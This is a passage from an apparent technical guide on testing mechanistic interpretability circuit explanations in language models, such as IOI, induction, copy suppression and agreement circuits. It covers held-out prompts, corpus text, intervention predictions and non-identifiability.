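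The tester also has to decide how to treat the start of the text, where many heads put much of their attention regardless of the passage's content. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to a marker at the start, 0.3 to the previous token and 0.1 to everything else. The head fails the test if the tester counts the marker and passes if the tester leaves it out. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent an attention tool that leaves the marker out and rescales the remaining weights.

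### How much of the induction story holds on web text

The IOI circuit also contains induction heads, which researchers usually describe as continuing repeated sequences. If "Dursley" has appeared once and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and copies it. The standard account of how this works makes three claims:

- The head's query, which determines what it looks for, depends only on the current token, "urs".
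- The keys, which determine where it finds a match, come from a previous-token head that has recorded "urs" at the position of "ley".
- The head copies the token it finds there, using only that token's own embedding, the vector the model assigns to it before any layer has run.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), from Redwood Research, tested these claims on OpenWebText in a two-layer model with no MLPs. It used causal scrubbing, which replaces every activation that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The researchers tested the model only after tokens for which repeating an earlier continuation tends to be a good guess. This was a good filter because it didn't depend on the actual next token or on whether induction would have worked in a particular passage.

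The model's loss on these positions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on unrelated text. The scores below show how much of this 0.053 increase each version of the explanation avoided.

| Explanation | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Standard account | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
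| Also lets the heads match on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 91% |
| Replaces that with a simple description of three of those heads | 86% |
| Adds special cases for the previous-token head | 89% |

Tested separately, the claim about copying recovered 90%, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries only 51%. So the standard account was mainly wrong about the queries, which use more than the current token. In "Mrs. Durs", for example, the heads can match the "D" as well as the "urs".

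The later version is worth having despite the fall from 91% to 86%, because it makes a more specific claim that could have failed badly. The 91% version lets four heads do whatever they normally do, without describing it. The 86% version treats three of them as if they always attended to the current token.

The last row shows that, in ordinary text, the previous-token head in this model doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". At a full stop, it often attends to the full stop itself. Irregularities like these might partly explain results such as the 42% for head 2.6, though that head belongs to a different model.

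The standard account came from earlier work, so its score of 35% is close to a held-out test. The researchers wrote the later versions in response to the scores of earlier ones, which makes the 89% a score on revision data. These scores apply only to the selected tokens, and recovery was lower when the researchers included all tokens.

Before sharing the result, the researchers asked some of the people who wrote the original induction-heads paper to guess how much loss the standard account would recover. Their guesses were roughly right, so they apparently knew that the standard account left a lot out. Someone who had seen only the usual diagram would have had no reason to guess 35%.

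### Do heads found on random tokens matter in real text?

Researchers often look for induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, because only the repetition can help the model predict what comes next. Heads found this way may do little on real text. Xu tested this in OLMoE, a language model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Four heads had stood out on sequences of the form "A B ... A", where the model should predict "B". Xu then ablated them on OpenWebText passages, at positions where the next token had appeared earlier in the passage.

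Ablating the heads affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating randomly chosen heads from the same layers, and affected the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. Ablating the corresponding heads in Pythia-410M also made predictions worse on real text. This is fairly good evidence that heads found on artificial data also help predict ordinary text.

It is weaker evidence that they do induction there. Xu's filter uses the answer, since it keeps a position only if the next token appeared earlier in the text. It also keeps many positions that don't involve induction. If the next word is "the" and "the" occurred anywhere earlier, the position qualifies, even if no sequence is repeating. A stricter test would keep only positions where the current token has appeared before, then compare passages where the same token follows it again with passages where a different token does.

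The comparison with random heads is also less stable than the ratios suggest, because it relies on a single random choice. In another ablation test, on synthetic data, Xu repeated the random choice eight more times. OLMoE's accuracy after ablation ranged from 3.85% to 15.6%, compared with 4.8% with nothing ablated. Since removing random heads sometimes tripled accuracy, one random set is a poor guide, and a tester should use many and report the spread.

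### Copy suppression

The most thorough corpus test of any head in the IOI circuit concerns 10.7, one of the two negative name movers. Wang and colleagues could only speculate about why it lowers the logit of the right name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what the same head does across OpenWebText and proposed a general account:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
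2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers that token's logit.

After "All's fair in love and", for example, the early layers predict "love" again. The head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. On an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The head also lowers the logits for "Adobe" and "Beijing" when the model is about to repeat them wrongly, so "negative name mover" describes only a special case of what the head does.

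To measure how much of the head's behaviour this covers, the researchers removed everything else it does. At each position they kept only what the head takes from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts will come next. From that they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token being attended to. They replaced the rest with averages and calculated

effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_ablated.

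D_kept is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities when only the proposed mechanism remains, and D_ablated is the average change when the head's whole direct contribution is replaced by its mean. Both changes are measured by KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. The result was 76.9%.

Keeping only copy suppression avoids 76.9% of the disturbance caused by ablating the head, which doesn't mean that the explanation is right about 76.9% of passages. The calculation uses the head's real attention weights, so it doesn't test whether anyone could predict how strongly the head will act on a new passage. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain precisely when copy suppression happens or how strong it is.

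Limiting which tokens the head can read from preserves 95.2% of its effect, while limiting what it can write preserves 81.1%. Most of the missing 23% therefore comes from what the head writes, which includes more than lowering the logit of the attended token. The next version of the explanation should first account for these other outputs.

The score also depends on which passages the tester looks at. McDougall and colleagues sorted the text positions into 100 groups by how much ablating the head changed the output. In the group with the largest changes, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect. Someone who looked only at such examples would have overestimated how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains across the corpus. The sixth step of the procedure therefore samples from every part of the ranking.

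Copy suppression also helps explain a puzzle from the original templates. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the negative name movers pushed less against "Mary". Copy suppression implies this, because the model predicts "Mary" less strongly and there is less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculate that the two negative heads provide 39% of the compensation for the lost name movers. The rest comes from backup heads, which work differently.

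### Inhibition outside IOI

The S-inhibition heads also do something broader on open text. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked at OpenWebText passages in which these heads attend strongly to some token, and many of the passages contained lists. At the end of "serotonin, dopamine, and", the heads attend to the items already mentioned, presumably so that the model won't repeat them. On this view, avoiding "John" in an IOI prompt is one case of avoiding items already mentioned. The IOI explanation makes no prediction about such lists, although the same heads are active there.

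This evidence consists of selected examples, so it doesn't show how often the heads behave this way or what else they do. Similar-looking examples can come from heads with a different role. Merullo and colleagues found that several other heads, including 8.3, had broadly similar attention patterns on open text, though with less of a preference for earlier items in lists. But 8.3 did not act as an inhibition head on IOI prompts. Removing the part of it most closely connected to name mover 9.9 changed 9.9's preference between the two names by less than 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1.

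They suspected that head 8.3 instead picks out words that would make sense next. In a controlled test, it attended to "pork" much more from "eating" than from "drinking". They then took OpenWebText passages in which head 8.3 attends strongly to a word and artificially added its signal, expecting this to change how much head 9.9 attends to the same word. On average, head 9.9's attention shifted slightly in the expected direction, but the results varied from passage to passage.

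They suggest that answers longer than one token are one reason for this. If the model is about to repeat "the corridor", head 8.3 attends to "corridor", while head 9.9 has to attend to "the" to copy the phrase from its beginning. The prediction that both heads should attend to the same word is then wrong, even if they are working together. This problem never comes up in a template where every answer is a single token.

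A stricter test of the claim about lists would filter a corpus for lists of at least three items, without looking at the heads, and cut each passage just before the last item. If the claim is right, the heads should attend more to the earlier items than to other nouns at similar distances, and ablating the heads should make the model more likely to repeat an item.

### When a role name describes the template

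In the IOI templates, every plausible answer is a name, so a head that specifically copies names would look the same as one that copies any suitable word. Researchers would probably call both "name movers".

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that the second description fits better in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model. Its prompts mention, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then ask what colour the pencil is. Many of the heads that copy names on IOI prompts copy colours on these. Of the 32 most important heads for each task, 25 were the same. This shows that the word "name" in the label came from the choice of prompts. The colour prompts also come from a template, so they don't show what the heads do on natural text.

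The model also uses the duplicate signal differently in the two tasks. It uses the second "John" in IOI prompts to identify the name to avoid, and the second "pencil" in the colour prompts to help find the colour it should copy. Heads that detect repeats can therefore be called "duplicate token heads" on both tasks, but a reader who applied step 2 of the IOI rule, "discard any name that occurs more than once", to all repeated words would wrongly discard "pencil" in the colour task.

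The inhibition heads were also active on the colour prompts, where they attended to several colour words at once, including the answer to a worked example earlier in the prompt. Replacing their outputs with outputs from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%, so the heads were slightly reducing performance. This is a good reason to rank corpus passages by the effect of ablating a component and not by its attention. A ranking by attention would wrongly count the colour prompts as cases where these heads perform their usual function.

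A corpus test of the name mover heads should therefore test separately the two claims that their label implies. The first is that, at the position where the model predicts the next word, the head raises the logit of whatever it attends to. The second is that the head attends to names more than to other equally plausible next words. The first claim could hold across a whole corpus even if the second fails everywhere outside the IOI templates.

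### An agreement circuit on Wikipedia sentences

A complete circuit has also carried over to corpus sentences, though for a simpler task than IOI. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. They used prompts such as "The guard near the doctors" to build a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject encode whether it is singular or plural, the head moves this information to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons adjust the verbs' logits.

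They then collected 80 sentences from WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones. For each sentence they wrote a version with the other number, so that "The origins of Imagism are" became "The origin of Imagism is". They scored the circuit in two ways:

- *Necessity* is how much of the model's preference for the right verb disappears when the circuit is mean-ablated.
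- *Sufficiency* is how far the preference moves towards the other sentence's verb when the circuit's activations come from that sentence.

| Prompts | Necessity | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original template | 78% | 83% |
| Template with no phrase after the subject | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText sentences | 73% | 82% |
| Original template with an adverb added | – | 42% |

On the WikiText sentences, the model initially gave the right verb a log probability that was on average 4.29 higher than the wrong verb's. A sufficiency of 82% means that the swap moved this difference to about −2.3, so the model gave the higher probability to the verb that matched the other sentence. That is a strong result for a circuit containing about one in 6,000 of the neurons in the parts of the model it covers.

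The sentences are less varied than the term "natural text" suggests, however. All 80 begin with "The", and about three quarters continue with a noun and "of", as in "The walls of the nave". This pattern has the same structure as the original template, with a different preposition. The result shows that the circuit works on real vocabulary and some much longer phrases, but it provides little evidence about questions, sentences with pronouns as subjects, or sentences where the subject comes late.

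The adverb result shows that a small change in structure can matter more than the move to real sentences. When Yao and colleagues added a word such as "often" to the end of the template, giving "The guard near the doctors often", swapping the circuit's activations reduced the model's preference for the original verb from 3.70 to 0.56 but no longer reversed it. They suggest that the last group of neurons may work only when the verb comes straight after a noun phrase.

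None of the 80 WikiText sentences has an adverb like this before the verb, so the corpus test could not have found the failure. The sample contains only forms of "be" and "have", and English usually puts "often" after "is" or "are" but before other verbs, as in "the guard often sleeps". A filter that accepted any present-tense verb would find many such sentences, and the tester could then measure how much ordinary agreement the circuit misses.

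## What a pass or a failure shows about the mechanism

The agreement circuit of Yao and colleagues passed on Wikipedia sentences and failed when an adverb came before the verb. Neither result establishes whether the circuit is the model's mechanism, because an account of a mechanism can predict well even if it is wrong, or badly even if it is correct. Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation should predict the model's behavior or describe its mechanism.

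### Forecasting which rule a model has learned

Li and colleagues tried to predict how models would treat new inputs by looking at their internals on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data:

- *Equal count*: a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- *Nested*: a string is true if, in addition, no bracket closes before it opens.

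Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like "(())", or had neither property, like "((()". A model could therefore label them all correctly by learning to check either property. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but weren't properly nested, so the two checks gave opposite answers.

The models had one to three layers, and the researchers varied the number of heads, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the starting weights and the order of the data. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but their answers differed on the 1,000 new ones. Sixty-six followed the equal-count rule on every string, and 28 followed the nested rule on at least 90% of them. Another 18, all with a single layer, labeled a string true if it began with an opening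 bracket. They can't have used this rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones.

The forecasts came from attention at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. Some heads separated the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from those where they hadn't. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. They predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nested rule on new strings.

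Among the 180 models with two or three layers, the prediction that a model with a hierarchical head would mostly follow the nested rule was right 96% of the time. This prediction identified only 68% of the models that mostly followed the rule, because the others had no detectable hierarchical head. The researchers also tested forecasts on held-out models using AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

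| Predictor | Held-out models | Held-out training settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The best predictor of a held-out model's rule used no information about the model's internals. But for an unseen combination of depth and weight decay, it was hardly better than guessing, while the forecasts based on attention kept much of their predictive value.

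Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb will start with "Doesn't". A head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary predicted the correct rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. This is only slightly better than predicting the correct rule for every model. The figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed that rule, so the constant prediction would be right about 53 times, compared with about 57 for the head.

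### Heads that work against the rule they predict

The hierarchical heads in the bracket models came in two main types. A *violation-detecting* head always attends to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening brackets so far. A *sign-matching* head attends to those positions only if closing brackets also outnumber opening brackets in the whole string, and otherwise attends to the other positions. Sign-matching heads were much more common.

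To test whether the heads implement the nested rule, the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the rule less, as expected if those heads help implement it, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more. Mean ablation and changing one head at a time produced the same pattern. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore indicates that a model has learned the nested rule, even though these heads make it follow the rule less well.

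For this comparison, however, Li and colleagues classified heads by their attention on the new strings, whereas the forecasts used attention on familiar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on new ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nested rule. The heads that work against the rule are therefore not exactly the heads used to forecast it. In the question task, ablating the relevant heads changed the results by less than a percentage point. Li and colleagues describe the reversal as a proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

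Their other finding about ablation matters more for testing circuits. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, though it often had large effects on new strings. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, perhaps partly because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed. Someone who ablated these heads only on familiar strings could easily conclude that they don't matter. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms make up for the loss on familiar data but become unreliable on new data.

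### Predicting correctness from causal variables

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that the features a model uses to produce its answers predicted its behaviour on new data most reliably. They predicted whether a model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered each prompt correctly on five tasks, including IOI. They altered the prompts in ways that shouldn't change the answer but did make the model less accurate. On IOI, its accuracy fell from 98% to 83% with names from another language, and to 71% with rephrased templates.

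Both of their methods start from an algorithm that earlier work proposed for the task and use distributed alignment search to find where the model represents the algorithm's variables. For IOI, the variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name.

*Counterfactual simulation* tests whether that variable still works on the new prompt:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its representation of the variable.
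2. Copy this representation into runs on familiar prompts.
3. Check how often the model then gives the answer that the algorithm implies.

If the answer to the new prompt is the second name, copying the representation into "When Diana and Oscar went to the store, Oscar gave a drink to" should change the model's answer from "Diana" to "Oscar". The more reliably this happens across familiar prompts, the more likely the model is to answer the new prompt correctly.

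*Value probing* takes less compute. The researchers train a simple classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value, then apply it to the new prompt. If the classifier isn't confident in either value, they predict that the model's answer is wrong.

The table gives AUROC scores for IOI, on test sets in which half of the model's answers were right.

| Method | Familiar prompts | Names from another language |
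| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Value probing | 0.804 | 0.611 |
| Correctness classifier on the causal variable | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Correctness classifier on the last prompt token | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Model's own confidence | 0.935 | 0.767 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten tests with altered prompts, and improved the average score by 13.84% over existing methods. Its advantage was smaller where researchers know little about the mechanism. On familiar multiple-choice exam questions, the model's confidence scored slightly higher (0.810 against 0.785).

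Three of the methods in the table use the same causal variable, yet their scores on foreign names range from 0.611 to 0.997, so identifying the right variable is evidently not enough for a high score. The highest-scoring method tested whether the variable could still produce the right answer, while the other two only read its value.

### How far the two studies conflict

Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole model follows by comparing it with many other models, and they don't need its activations on any new string. Huang and colleagues instead judge one answer at a time, after the model has processed the new prompt.

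A side effect of training can help with the first kind of prediction. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers. The link can be used without assuming that hair colour causes the response. But there's no particular reason to expect a side effect to change on the prompts where the mechanism fails, so it's less likely to help with the second kind of prediction.

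They do conflict over one general claim, Huang and colleagues' view that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The sign-matching heads are a modest counterexample. Huang and colleagues' results also show that a causal role doesn't guarantee predictive value. Some early-layer representations had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

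Someone testing the IOI explanation has one model, GPT-2 small, and many prompts, which is closer to the second situation. They can't use a correlation across hundreds of models unless someone trains those models.

### When several explanations fit

A successful prediction favors an explanation only over alternatives that predict a different result. If several incompatible explanations make the same predictions on every test, the tests can't distinguish between them, and the explanation is *non-identifiable* from that evidence.

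Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed how many explanations can fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 subcircuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. Most of these contradict one another, and choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. Interchange interventions didn't identify a single explanation either, because the two different XOR algorithms they tested both matched the network perfectly.

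In an informal series of experiments posted online in 2026, the experimenters tried to choose between two such subcircuits in another tiny XOR network. Both subcircuits matched the full network on the four standard inputs, and both disagreed with it at similar rates when the inputs were noisy. Inputs far outside the normal range, such as 10 in place of 1, didn't separate them either. When the experimenters retrained the network without noise, the leading subcircuits differed more, but one did better with noisy inputs and the other with extreme inputs.

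When the experimenters set neurons shared by the network and subcircuit to values from the normal range, one of the two candidate subcircuits matched the network's response slightly better than the other. Extreme values were less informative, because these neurons' outputs level off and most subcircuits passed. The experimenters also set neurons outside each subcircuit to extreme values, which should have made no difference if the subcircuit were the whole explanation. Both candidates failed this test, so even the better one was incomplete.

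In larger models, too, very different circuits can pass the same test. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits that were as different as possible. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that ranked the right name first on every test prompt and shared only 96 edges. Twenty such circuits had 11 edges in common.

They also found a circuit of three edges that was right on 86.7% of prompts with everything else set to zero. It runs from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. In the full model, head 10.7 is a negative name mover that lowers the logit of "Mary". The small circuit removes the inputs that direct the head's attention. Presumably the head then attends evenly to the whole prompt and lowers the logit of "John" more, because "John" occurs twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a mechanism that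 the full model doesn't use.

New prompts could expose this. On TripleIO, where "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice, the three-edge circuit should prefer "John", but GPT-2 small prefers "Mary". A stricter target also reduces the number of candidate circuits, which is another reason to score the model's mistakes. With another search method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 0.064 when the search rewarded right answers, but by 0.34 when it rewarded matching the model's whole output distribution.

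Groups of neurons can be interchangeable too, so showing that a group can change an answer doesn't show that the model needs that group. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying 12 neurons' activations from a question about the first step often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone.

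Researchers haven't settled how often such alternative circuits are different mechanisms. The ones that Makou and colleagues compared were interchangeable, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its own are not, so each case needs a separate transfer test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability that need different remedies. If the explanations are so flexible that many fit the data, researchers should restrict what counts as an explanation. If the model has several routes that can each produce the behaviour alone, researchers need more targeted interventions. If several explanations still fit, the paper recommends reporting them all. For a held-out test, this means naming the main rival explanations on the prediction sheet and including inputs or interventions for which their predictions differ.

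### Prediction or mechanism as the aim

Li and colleagues take the position that philosophers of science call instrumentalism, which holds that a scientific concept should predict what we can observe and doesn't have to correspond to a real part of the system. They argue on practical grounds that people who use a model need to know where it will fail, much as engineers need to know an instrument's tolerances. Checking a forecast against new inputs is much easier than checking that a mechanism is the true one, since many mechanisms may fit the same evidence. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists also use different formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

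The opposing position is that an explanation should describe what happens inside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a valid mechanistic explanation as one that refers to real entities in the model, traces a step-by-step causal chain and makes testable predictions. A list of important components doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a head that only correlates with a rule, however well it predicts. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* describes researchers who located the layers that carry a fact in a language model but didn't know how the model used the fact. Intervening on those layers to edit the fact was less effective than they expected.

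The best argument for this position is that people want to change models as well as forecast their behaviour. Suppose an engineer sees that sign-matching heads correlate with the nested rule and disables them to weaken the rule. In Li and colleagues' experiment, disabling them would strengthen the rule. A correlation also doesn't indicate when it will stop holding. Depth, width and weight decay predicted the models' rules very well until the researchers tried a new combination of settings. Knowing why a predictor works at least gives some idea of which changes will make it fail.

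Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Briefly silencing a particular brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the singing recovers. The immediate effect comes partly from disturbing other circuits, so it doesn't show what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving predictions from each account of a component's role, including what should not change, and looking for interventions where those predictions differ.

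Forecasting a model's behavior and finding its true mechanism are both legitimate aims, but a circuit explanation makes a claim about the mechanism because it gives heads roles such as "name mover". A researcher who only wants forecasts can drop the role labels and report the correlation, as long as it beats simple baselines. Finding the true mechanism still requires the predictions, because without them researchers have no evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

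### How a correct account can fail to predict

An output depends on the whole model, so a correct account of some parts can lead to a wrong prediction. Li and colleagues' 18 single-layer models are an extreme case. A researcher could have described exactly how these models label familiar strings and still been wrong about new ones, where the first-bracket shortcut determines the label. Li and colleagues suspect that this shortcut is left over from early training and that the models suppress it on familiar strings.

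A correct account can also be too vague to give a prediction. For example, the copy suppression account of head 10.7 can't be used to predict how strongly the head will act on a given passage.

Every prediction relies on the explanation and on other assumptions: that the input is within scope, that the tester has read the explanation correctly, and that no other component interferes. A failed prediction shows that the explanation or at least one of these assumptions is wrong. The tester can often find out which by checking the predictions about individual components on the same inputs. For instance, in the "Mary Park" experiment, the duplicate token heads did detect the repeated name, so the problem had to be in a later step of the explanation.

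If an author blames an unknown component for every failure, no result can count against the explanation. The author should name the component, predict the effect of ablating it, and test that prediction on new inputs.

### What to do with each outcome

To use the table below, a tester has to decide beforehand what counts as a pass:

- **Outputs:** the explanation beats the baselines on held-out constructed prompts, and predicts some of the model's mistakes.
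- **Interventions:** new interventions have the predicted effects, and the controls don't.
- **Natural text:** the predictions about outputs also hold on corpus passages within the stated scope.

| Outputs | Interventions | Natural text | What this supports | What to do next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The account of the mechanism, against the rivals tested | Look for a rival that also passes, and a test that separates them |
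| Pass | Pass | Fail | The account, but only on constructed prompts | Narrow the scope, then study the passages that failed |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | A good rule for outputs, with wrong or incomplete roles | Check for backup components. If there are none, drop the narrative and keep the rule |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | A rule for the constructed prompts | Drop the narrative and limit the rule to those prompts |
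| Fail | Pass | Pass | The roles, and a rule that works on common cases | Narrow the scope to exclude the prompts that failed, or add components to cover them |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The roles of some parts | Add components |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Very little, since the passages may be easy | Compare with the baselines on the same passages. If there is no gain, drop the narrative |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Nothing beyond the original observations | Drop the narrative |

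Predictions about interventions are the easiest to get right for the wrong reason. Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that seemed to matter when it answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The result held on rephrased questions, and on ten new questions the reduction was 24%. These results suggest that the neurons hold information about the capital, but they could have another explanation.

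Replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model depends on the neurons having roughly their usual values, but there's no sign that they carry information about Paris. The prediction sheet should therefore include the intervention that the role label implies, which here is swapping the information about one capital for information about another.

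Narrowing the scope is reasonable when the failures share a property that someone can recognise without running the model, such as an adverb before the verb. Limiting the scope to "prompts on which the explanation works" does not meet this condition. The narrower explanation also needs a fresh test.

Adding components can improve a circuit without improving the explanation. The IOI explanation predicts none of GPT-2 small's mistakes, so it fails on outputs, but several of its predictions about interventions have held up. The next step is therefore to add components, and the ones Zhang and colleagues added recovered most of the mistakes. The written explanation will improve only when someone describes the role of those components well enough to predict, from a new prompt, that the model will choose the wrong name.
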